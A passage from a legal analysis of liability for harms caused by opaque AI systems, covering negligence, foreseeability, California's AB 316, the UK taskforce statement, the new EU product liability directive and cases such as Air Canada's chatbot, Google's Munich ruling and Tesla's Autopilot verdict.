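Andrew Selbst was less optimistic in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), which is about people who use AI to help them make decisions. Suppose a doctor uses a diagnostic tool that misdiagnoses 5 per cent of patients, and cannot see the patterns it relies on. The doctor can foresee that the tool will sometimes be wrong but cannot tell whether it is wrong about a particular patient. Ignoring the tool might harm more people than trusting it. Selbst thought that negligence law might leave misdiagnosed patients without compensation, and that society would probably need a no-fault way to compensate them.

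Kroll's argument is strongest against a company that chose and tested a system, while Selbst's is strongest in defense of an individual user who did neither. A hospital that bought an AI tool without checking its error rates could be negligent even if its doctors were not.

### The cost of taking care

A defendant who could foresee a harm is negligent only if they also failed to take a precaution that was worth taking. American lawyers often explain this with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while the man who should have been aboard was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent for not taking a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < PL.

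If the chemical plant's system has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a fire that would cost the neighbours $30 million, the expected loss is 0.01 × $30 million = $300,000 a year. A yearly test that removes the whole risk for $200,000 saves $100,000 more than it costs, so a plant that skips it is negligent. If the test would remove only half the risk, it would save $150,000, which is less than it costs, and the plant may skip it. At this price, the test has to remove at least two thirds of the risk to be worth its cost.

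The result is sensitive to the estimate of the risk:

| Yearly chance of fire | Expected loss | Does the plant owe a $200,000 test that removes all of the risk? | And one that removes half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $150,000 | No | No |
| 1% | $300,000 | Yes | No |
| 2% | $600,000 | Yes | Yes |

These calculations don't require knowing how the network works, but they do require an estimate of how often it will fail, which is difficult to make for a rare disaster. If the plant runs the system through 100 simulated years without a fire, it can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the yearly chance of a fire is below about 3 per cent, so the expected loss could still be almost $900,000. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 simulated years without a fire, and the result is valid only if the simulation includes the conditions that cause failures in real life.

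Opacity makes the plant's position harder. Engineers can see that a simple controller always opens the valve at 80 degrees, but they depend on tests to learn how a neural network behaves. This is a reason to add safeguards. Suppose a separate switch that shuts the process down at 90 degrees costs $50,000 a year and prevents nine fires out of ten. It saves $270,000, so the plant's duty of care clearly requires it. The remaining expected loss is $30,000, so the $200,000 test is no longer worth the money, and the plant can meet its duty without finding out why the network lets tanks overheat.

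Juries seldom do this arithmetic. English courts weigh the same factors without using a formula, comparing the likelihood and seriousness of harm with the cost of avoiding it. The formula also can't be applied to a failure that nobody has imagined, because nobody can estimate its probability.

### Whose knowledge counts when software makes the deal

*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, is the leading case on the state of mind behind an automated transaction. B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies through software. Its programmer had set the software to sell ether at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the usual rate, when the market supplied too few orders to calculate a sensible price. An oversight at Quoine, the exchange, cut off the flow of orders. Quoine's software then closed some customers' positions by buying ether from B2C2 at the fallback price.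 Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because B2C2 must have known that the buyers were making a mistake. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they took place. The majority of the court looked at what the programmer knew or believed from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were formed. It found that he had not set the price to exploit somebody's mistake, so B2C2 won. Jonathan Mance, a British judge on the court, disagreed and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

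The software in this case did exactly what its programmer had written. The programmer had some reason for choosing the figure 10, and a court can investigate that reason. With a learned trading strategy, the developer may never have thought about the price, and a court that considered only the developer's thoughts would face the gap Bathaee described. The court could still apply Mance's approach or examine what the people who kept the system running knew. If a firm's logs show for three months that its system places large orders and cancels them as soon as prices move, the firm can hardly keep claiming that it doesn't know what the system is doing.

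The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggest a more general solution in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Because AI systems have no intentions, they argue, courts should apply objective standards, such as reasonable care, to the people and companies that use these systems. This works for compensation but is less attractive for fraud and serious crimes, where a conviction is supposed to require a guilty mind.

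### A chatbot and a search summary

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-price flight to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its policy required passengers to apply before the flight. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), another analysis of the Californian bill, Air Canada called the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal that heard Moffatt's claim put this more cautiously, in a passage quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, writing that Air Canada was "in effect" suggesting it. The tribunal called the suggestion remarkable, held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt $812.02 in damages and fees.

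*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims decision from British Columbia that binds no other court, is often cited for more than it decided. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so nobody argued in any detail that its answer was unforeseeable. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company would struggle to argue that it could not foresee the need to keep its chatbot consistent with its published policy.

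On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, Germany, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop publishing false statements about two linked publishing companies. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of the companies' online shop. Anyone who accepted the suggestion got an AI Overview, a summary written by AI, that began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of dishonest practices. It tied the companies to unrelated businesses. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention the companies.

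The companies emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. In court, Google argued that users could check the linked pages and knew not to trust AI blindly. It also pointed out that the text had since changed.

The court held Google directly responsible because the summary was Google's own statement and only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. Google could have found the mistake by comparing the summary with the underlying pages, without studying the model. The court did not accept that publishers are relieved of responsibility because readers can check their statements. When it weighed free speech, it gave the algorithm's opinion less protection in this case than a person's would have received,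 because an algorithm's opinion expresses nobody's conviction.

However, the companies were asking for an injunction, and under German law a court can order a person who causes this kind of interference to stop, whether or not they were at fault. Google could not have won by proving that the false summary was unforeseeable. Unforeseeability would matter in a claim for damages, which in German law generally requires intent or negligence. Even then, Google would have difficulty explaining what happened after 2 February. The court thought a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but did not need to settle the point, because Google had received a complaint and had not made the comparison.

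*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes the case as part of a pattern, since courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached similar results under competition law or personality rights. The pattern is not yet settled, because the Hamm court has allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

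In *AI and Liability*, security expert Schneier (2026) defends the Munich and Air Canada decisions by arguing that if a company is liable for its human writers' errors but not for its AI's, it has a reason to replace the writers even if the AI makes more mistakes. He also cites tests in which AI Overviews contained mistakes about 10 per cent of the time. At that rate, Google can be certain that a great many summaries will be wrong, even though it cannot predict which ones.

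### California's ban on blaming the machine

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. It bars them from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still present any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence that another person or entity was at fault.

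If the fire had happened in California, AB 316 would have barred the fourth step of the plant's defence, the claim that the company owes nothing because the system overheated the tank by its own decision. The plant could still use the third step, arguing that no reasonable test would have revealed the problem and producing its test records.

The clause is oddly drafted, because the claimant in a negligence case normally has to prove causation and foreseeability, so a defendant who disputes them is not raising an affirmative defence. The most natural reading is that the legislature wanted to keep the evidence admissible whoever has the burden of proof. A harder case would be a defendant who argues that the system's unexpected behaviour broke the chain of causation between the company's carelessness and the injury. The act allows arguments about causation, but this one is in substance also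 the argument that the act forbids. A court could reasonably permit it only to the extent that it rests on what people could have foreseen.

The act also affects how a jury divides the blame. Because its supplier is a person or entity, the plant may say that the supplier was 40 per cent at fault. Assigning that share to the software would be difficult.

The version of the bill that committees considered in May and June 2025 lacked the clause on causation and foreseeability, and opponents objected largely to its absence. TechNet, a technology industry group, told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill would eliminate arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and so risked creating strict liability. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, objected that the state was deciding what defendants could not say before anyone had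 settled when claimants could sue. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce later told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that they understood the bill's purpose but feared it could exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault.

Both committees rejected this reading. The Senate committee answered that claimants would still have to prove every element of their case and that defendants could still bring evidence against it. But the opponents had some grounds for their worry, because the Assembly Judiciary Committee had written in an earlier analysis that the bill was meant to bar the contention that an AI system "acted unforeseeably". The final act protects all three subjects that TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce listed.

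The remaining effect of AB 316 is modest. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had used the banned defence successfully, and the Assembly committee thought it unlikely to succeed in California anyway. Claimants no longer have to argue about whether a machine can be to blame, which may help them with a jury, but the law does not help them prove that the company was careless.

### The English legal statement

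English law has reached a similar position without legislation. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which found existing private law largely adequate for AI, published its final statement on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind courts. But Whittaker, one of the experts the drafters consulted, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts and practitioners have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

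Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the panel's view that it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm that an AI system causes while acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The reference to "acts of the kind" applies the approach in *Hughes* to AI systems. Liability will also depend heavily on the system's abilities and limits, and on how closely people supervised it or should have supervised it.

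"Highly likely" is strong, since foreseeability alone does not make anyone negligent. Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, which discusses the panel's January draft, reports that people who develop or run AI systems will generally not be liable unless they were negligent. The two passages are consistent if the panel believes it is usually careless to let a system that could foreseeably do harm act alone without proper supervision. On that view, autonomy increases a company's exposure to liability, though the plant hoped it would reduce it.

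The draft also acknowledged that opacity can make it hard to establish why something happened, and that courts may need expert evidence. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final version says more about non-delegable duties, which an organisation cannot escape by giving the work to somebody else. Where such a duty exists, an organisation gains little by blaming its AI supplier.

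### Failures that reasonable testing would miss

A defendant can still win by arguing unpredictability if the failure was of a new kind, as in the English case of *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964). A worker knocked a lid into a vat of extremely hot liquid. Everyone thought the lid's material was safe, but it changed chemically at that temperature, and shortly afterwards the liquid erupted and burned another worker. The Court of Appeal ruled against the injured worker. It held that a splash was foreseeable but the eruption was not, because nobody at the time knew about the reaction.

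*Doughty* is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*, where foreseeable burns were enough for liability however they came about. The difference depends largely on how broadly the judges described the danger, and a court dealing with a new AI failure could also choose a broad or narrow description. To benefit from a narrow one, the chemical plant would need to show that nobody in the field had reported this sort of failure, that its tests were as thorough as the risk justified, and that no cheap general safeguard would have prevented the fire. The biggest obstacle is the cut-off switch, which works whether or not anyone foresaw the particular fault. If the plant had left it out, evidence that neural networks are hard to understand would do little to help its case.

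The neighbours might reply that the plant knew its system was unpredictable, so any harm it did was foreseeable. This is persuasive if the plant gave the system dangerous work without supervision. But taken literally, it would make every accident with a learning system the owner's fault, which is in effect strict liability. Knowing that a system sometimes behaves strangely is a reason to limit and watch it, but doesn't show which further precaution the owner should have taken.

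A defendant can also deny fault more easily when it is far removed from the accident. The company that trained a general-purpose model may know nothing about the plant that later uses it, and Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the panel's view that such developers will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. The panel is also reluctant to hold a developer liable when a bad actor misuses its system. Pinsent Masons explains that the AI would have to be obviously dangerous, or the developer would have to have had a power to prevent the misuse and failed to use it when it should have.

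If the defence succeeds, the neighbours may get nothing. According to Slaughter and May, when no one is at fault under English law, the person harmed typically bears the loss, unless a contract provides otherwise or an exception applies, such as for injury by a defective product. The defence is also short-lived, because once reports of the first fire have circulated, the next plant that runs the same system can foresee another one.

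## Proving a defect in a product nobody can fully explain

Although product liability does not depend on carelessness, an injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. An opaque AI system can make both hard to prove.

Suppose a phone app for people with diabetes uses a neural network to calculate insulin doses from the user's blood sugar, latest meal and recent doses. It recommends 40 units to a new user who needs about 4. He injects that dose, loses consciousness and suffers brain damage. The app's log shows that he entered everything correctly. When an engineer runs the stored model on the same numbers, it recommends 40 units again, but no expert can find out why.

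The manufacturer may argue that the patient has proved a bad result but not a defect. Every method of setting doses is sometimes wrong, and the patient cannot point to the design decision, line of code or training record that caused this error.

### Inferring a defect from the accident

In a negligence claim, the patient would look for a careless decision, such as failing to test the app on readings like his or releasing it without a maximum dose. If he found none, he could turn to res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a court infer carelessness from the accident. In the English case *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, who could not show how it had happened. The court reasoned that barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless somebody was careless, and left the owner to prove otherwise.

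The rule normally applies if accidents of that kind rarely happen without negligence and the defendant controlled whatever caused this one. The manufacturer trained the network and wrote the app, so control is easy to show. The other condition is harder to show, because carefully built models also make mistakes. A slightly high dose would be weak evidence of negligence, but a tenfold overdose is much stronger evidence, since even a crude check would have stopped it.

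American product liability has a similar rule, the malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer a defect rather than carelessness. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and lawyers, set it out in a 1998 restatement of product liability law that many state courts follow. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and the evidence must show that other causes were not solely responsible. A driver whose new car's brakes fail does not have to identify the broken part, but does have to address other likely explanations, such as bad maintenance.

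Courts have already accepted this sort of inference about software faults that nobody could trace. In 2013 a federal judge in California let Ida St. John's claim over the sudden acceleration of her Toyota go to a jury, although her experts had not identified a precise software fault or reproduced the acceleration. The same year an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million over another Toyota crash. Michael Barr, a software expert, had testified that weaknesses in the throttle software could make a car accelerate without leaving a physical trace.

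People wrote Toyota's code, so experts could at least search it for mistakes. The insulin patient's experts cannot search a trained network this way, but the malfunction doctrine does not require them to. The patient can show that the app failed badly in normal use. The log shows that he did not mistype his blood sugar, which would be hard for him to prove without it.

The doctrine is much less useful for ordinary errors. If a scan-reading model misses a faint tumour that many radiologists would also miss, that is not the kind of mistake that usually results from a defect. The patient then needs to show that the manufacturer should have designed the model differently.

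### Whether a simpler model is a safer design

Under the 1998 restatement, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Some states ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. California uses both approaches, and since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant there who shows that the design caused the injury can require the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A manufacturer that cannot explain its own model is therefore worse off in California than in a state where the claimant has to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

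The insulin patient could propose a formula that people can read, and the manufacturer could reply that a less accurate formula is no reasonable alternative. This is a serious argument because the Restatement compares the overall safety of the two designs, and a formula that would have spared this patient but injured more of the others would not be an improvement. However, a less accurate formula could still be safer if its errors did less harm.

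Suppose that experts test three designs on 100,000 doses, and that a minor error does $100 of harm on average and a severe overdose $500,000:

| Design | Minor errors | Severe overdoses | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 2,000 | 4 | $2.2 million |
| Readable formula | 3,000 | 1 | $0.8 million |
| Neural network with a maximum dose | 2,000 | 1 | $0.7 million |

The formula makes about 50% more errors than the network but does much less harm. If it also caused four severe overdoses, the harm it caused would total $2.3 million and the manufacturer would win the argument. The maximum dose is a bigger problem for the manufacturer because it leaves the network in place and barely reduces accuracy. A claimant who proposes such a limit avoids the dispute about explainable models.

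The patient must also show that the alternative would have prevented his own injury. His experts can run his logged readings through the formula and see what it recommends. If it returns 4 units, he has good evidence of causation without knowing why the network returned 40. If it returns 38, the formula's better overall record does not help him prove causation.

Research gives little support to another argument he might make, that he or a nurse would have noticed the mistake if the app had used a model they could read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes than those who could not, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A stronger argument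 is that readable models let experts catch errors before a product reaches anyone, as the Pittsburgh doctors did with the rule about asthma.

Cost is a further obstacle. A patient who has to prove that an alternative was feasible may have to pay experts to build and test a rival model, probably with the manufacturer's own data. If he cannot afford to prove that a readable model would have worked, he loses, even if the manufacturer never tried one.

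### Two lawsuits over design choices

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how much a claimant can prove without explaining a neural network. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that he bent down to look for his phone and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

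Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator. Both sides needed to know what the car had detected, but Tesla said it did not have the data. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working for the plaintiffs found it on a chip from the car. The recovered files also confirmed that Tesla had received a snapshot of the collision within moments, according to a passage of their reporting reproduced by FlowingData (2025).

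PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* describes a video the hacker made from the data, which shows Autopilot plotting a path straight through the parked vehicle. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the company had not thought it had the data, and called the data "amazingly helpful". The data showed the jury what the system planned, but not why the network chose that path. The design claim did not require that explanation, because it concerned where Tesla allowed people to use Autopilot and how the car monitored them.

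In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, which made its share of the compensation $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending. Business groups support Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) summarises as opposing a legal duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". This is a dispute over what counts as a reasonable alternative design. If a manufacturer only has to match its competitors, a safeguard that none of them uses can never be required. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation.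 If that limit were based on Tesla's share, it would be about $128 million.

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with chatbot characters on the app Character.AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, her claims concerned decisions that people at the company had made, such as not checking users' ages and giving users no way to filter out sexual content. Nobody could have predicted the chatbot's replies word for word, and Garcia did not try to show why the model had written any particular one.

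In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. No court decided whether the design was defective. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle, and that the court dismissed the case but gave them 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) describes agreements in principle with several other families.

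The ruling on design is useful to other claimants, but it comes from one trial court at an early stage. It also leaves it hard to separate a product's design from its words. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but a tendency to encourage a suicidal user is harder to classify, because it results partly from how the company trained the model and the user experiences it only as words.

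### Software under the new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and addresses opacity directly. It applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, which had left products launched that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones.

Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product, and Recital 13 confirms that this covers AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. (Recitals are the numbered explanations before a directive's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no rules.) Recital 13 also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish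 on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

The insulin app counts as software under this distinction because its function is to calculate a dose. The developer of a general chatbot that gave the same figure in conversation might claim to have only supplied information. The patient could reasonably reply that the recital describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution", and that the chatbot produced the figure by running.

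Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold. Under recital 32, a manufacturer who designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The EU position goes further than California's AB 316, which still lets a defendant argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Under recital 31, a manufacturer cannot escape liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect, so a notice that the AI may make mistakes would not make the insulin app safe.

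Under Recital 30, a court may find a product defective without proof of an actual fault in it, if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This helps people whose own device cannot be examined. The recital cites life-sustaining medical devices as an example of products that warrant especially high expectations. The production series rule could matter a great deal for software, because every user of a given version may be running an identical model. If one patient proves that a version is dangerous, other patients using it should not have to prove it again.

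Under the directive, people can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost private data. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not count on their own, so the refused loan applicant has no claim under it.

### From a disclosure order to a presumption

Under Article 9, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present complicated evidence in an easily understood form. Under Recital 42, a defendant may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. For the insulin app, that could mean a table of every dose above 30 units that the model has recommended, with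 the readings behind it.

The order covers only evidence the defendant has, so it cannot recover a deleted model. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so if the app's maker bought its network from another company, the patient may need to sue that company too. Article 8 allows this if the network was a defective component.

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but requires courts to presume a defect in these situations:

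- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that it had to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Recital 46 includes products that lack the logging that the law requires.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. The recital's example is a glass bottle that explodes.
- The claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect, above all because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that a defect is likely.

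The last presumption can also cover causation. A separate rule presumes causation once the claimant has proved a defect and the damage is typical of that defect.

A tenfold overdose from correct readings looks a lot like an obvious malfunction, so the insulin patient may not need the presumption about complexity in Article 10(4). The manufacturer could object that a wrong number, unlike an exploding bottle, is obvious only to a doctor. The patient would then rely on that presumption, which applies when a defect is still too hard to prove after disclosure, and so addresses true inscrutability rather than secrecy.

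Recital 48 explains how courts should apply this rule to AI. Signs of complexity include machine learning and a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining an AI system's inner workings. The claimant has to argue that the difficulties are excessive but does not have to prove it. Nor can the claimant be required to explain the system's characteristics or how they make causation harder to establish, since that would require understanding the black box.

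The court decides case by case whether the presumption applies, and the use of AI does not trigger it automatically. The patient must still show that the product is likely to be defective or that the defect is likely to have caused his injury. His evidence could include the repeated overdose, complaints from other users and the formula's output when given the same readings.

How much this helps claimants depends on the country. German judges must normally be convinced of a fact, so a claim is much easier to prove if the claimant only has to show that the fact is likely. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so an Irish claimant gains little if "likely" means more likely than not. The directive does not define the word, and the Court of Justice will probably have to.

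The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions, but it can rebut causation much more easily than defect, because evidence about the patient's body or behaviour may exist even if nobody can explain the network. It might show that the patient injected twice, or that a kidney condition he never entered made a normal dose dangerous. Opacity makes defect harder to rebut, because a company that cannot explain a recommendation of 40 units will find it hard to prove that the recommendation did not come from a defect.

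### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under Article 11, a manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence. Under Recital 52, the test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the company knew. In a 1997 case about the old rules, an adviser to the Court of Justice said that a European producer might not reasonably have had access to, for example, research published in Manchuria only in Chinese.

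The defence depends on whether anyone could discover the defect, and people can discover that an app recommends a tenfold overdose without discovering why. It is therefore not enough for the insulin manufacturer to argue, correctly, that nobody knows how to find every dangerous rule in a neural network. If a search through realistic readings would have produced the overdose, the defence fails. It is more likely to succeed if the failure depends on a combination of inputs so rare that no known testing method would have reached it.

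The defence is weaker still when the manufacturer keeps control of the product. A manufacturer that can still send updates remains in control of its software, and under recital 52 the relevant knowledge covers the whole period of control. A testing method published in 2028 could therefore count against a model released in 2027. The manufacturer also cannot argue that the defect arose after sale if it came from an update, from missing safety updates or from learning within its control.

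Article 18 lets member states narrow the defence or exclude it. They may keep existing laws that hold companies liable even for undiscoverable defects, such as those Finland and Luxembourg had under the old rules. They may also introduce new laws of this kind for specific kinds of product if the public interest justifies it.

### National laws that carry out the directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line, and Germany has already passed its reform. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), described it as the first full overhaul of German product liability since 1989. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced the parliamentary vote for 8 October, and *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) gives 27 October as the law's official publication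 date. According to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), the law covers AI systems and cloud services, lets courts order disclosure and eases the burden of proof.

DIHK, Germany's national chamber of industry and commerce, told parliament that the bill's rules on proof went further than the directive required and would create disproportionate bureaucracy. If the rules do go further, they could breach Article 3, which forbids member states to be stricter or more lenient than the directive. But recital 43 leaves member states some freedom over procedure, including how specific a request for evidence must be.

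Austria is late in implementing the directive. Januschewsky found that consultation on its draft law ended on 12 November and that the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. The delay could disadvantage injured Austrians, since a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Until Austria acts, its courts can interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows, but a patient could not sue a manufacturer directly under Article 10.

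The old rules will matter for years because they still cover products that reached the market before 9 December. But an AI product can move to the new rules if an update or continuous learning substantially modifies it, because Recital 40 treats such a change as putting a new product on the market. For example, an insulin app from 2025 could come under the directive if its maker replaces the network in 2027.

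### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

The new directive mainly covers manufacturers and others who supply products. A hospital that uses a dosing system badly, or an employer whose hiring software discriminates, normally faces a claim under national fault rules, where the presumptions in Article 10 do not apply. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help claimants in such cases.

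Its disclosure rule covered high-risk AI systems, including many used in medicine, credit and employment. If a provider or user of such a system refused a direct request for evidence, someone still considering a lawsuit could have asked a court to order the company to hand it over. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

The other main rule concerned the causal link between a person's carelessness and a machine's output. Suppose a hospital ignored the instruction to have a nurse check every dose, and its system then gave an overdose. The patient can prove the carelessness and the injury, but perhaps not that the carelessness affected what the system did. The court would have presumed that link if it was reasonably likely in the circumstances. For high-risk systems, the defendant could have avoided the presumption by showing that the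 claimant had enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other systems, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

The proposal would not have created strict liability, since claimants would normally have had to prove the fault itself. Even so, the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. As a result, people harmed by an opaque system now have more difficulty suing its user than suing its maker.

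### Dividing liability between doctors and manufacturers

If a doctor had read the app's recommendation before the patient injected the insulin, the manufacturer would have tried to shift the blame to the doctor using the learned intermediary doctrine in American law. Under this doctrine, the maker of a drug or medical device normally meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who is supposed to weigh the risks. The doctrine makes sense when the doctor can assess the product. A doctor who sees only "40 units" can compare the number with normal practice but cannot assess the reasoning behind it.

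The 21st Century Cures Act, an American statute from 2016, draws a similar line. It exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so do not rely mainly on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. This exemption gives developers a reason to explain their systems, but it also leaves more responsibility with doctors, who have the means to catch a mistake.

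Opaque systems tend to need more regulatory scrutiny, which can protect their makers from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims about the safety of a device that has passed premarket approval, the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. Most AI devices go through lighter procedures, after which patients can usually still sue. But a patient injured by an AI device with premarket approval could lose a design-defect claim without any court considering the model.

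Doctors also have reason to be wary of unexplained advice. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that doctors are safest from liability when they follow the usual standard of care, whatever the AI recommends. A doctor who follows an AI's recommendation of an unusual dose may be liable if it is wrong, but one who ignores it will probably not be liable, even if it was right and the patient does worse. This encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes much of its value.

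Jurors may be more forgiving of doctors who follow unusual advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this on about 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They varied whether the AI recommended standard or unusual care and whether the doctor accepted the advice. Accepting advice to give standard care made the doctor look more reasonable, but rejecting advice to give unusual care gave no similar protection.

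Another experiment suggests that jurors respond to information about an AI's reliability even if nobody explains how it works. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues told participants about a radiologist who had missed a patient's brain bleed. When an AI had detected the bleed, about 73 per cent of participants sided with the patient, compared with 50 per cent when the AI had missed it too. The 73 per cent share fell to about 49 per cent when participants were told how often the AI's alarms were false. In a version about lung cancer, the same kind of information made a smaller difference that could have been due to chance. Participants in such studies read short descriptions and do not deliberate as a jury would, but the results give doctors and hospitals a good reason to ask for error rates before buying a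 system.

In the EU, explainability has less effect on whether the patient gets paid. Under Article 13, the manufacturer of a defective product cannot pay an injured person less because someone else also contributed to the harm. A doctor's failure to question a dose of 40 units could matter afterwards, when the manufacturer and the hospital's insurer divide the bill under national law. The patient's own fault can reduce the compensation, so the manufacturer would do better to argue that the patient should have noticed the dose.

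A hospital that builds its own dosing model may be unable to pass the claim on to anyone. Under Article 4, an organisation that develops a product for its own use is a manufacturer, and using the model on patients in the course of a commercial activity would count as putting it into service. The hospital would then owe compensation for a defect even if its doctors were not at fault.

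## Withholding evidence in court

The insulin patient had the app's log and an engineer who could rerun the stored model. Most people who challenge an AI system start with far less, because the company they accuse holds the model, the logs and the test results. They can request these in discovery, but the company can object that the material is irrelevant or too costly to produce.

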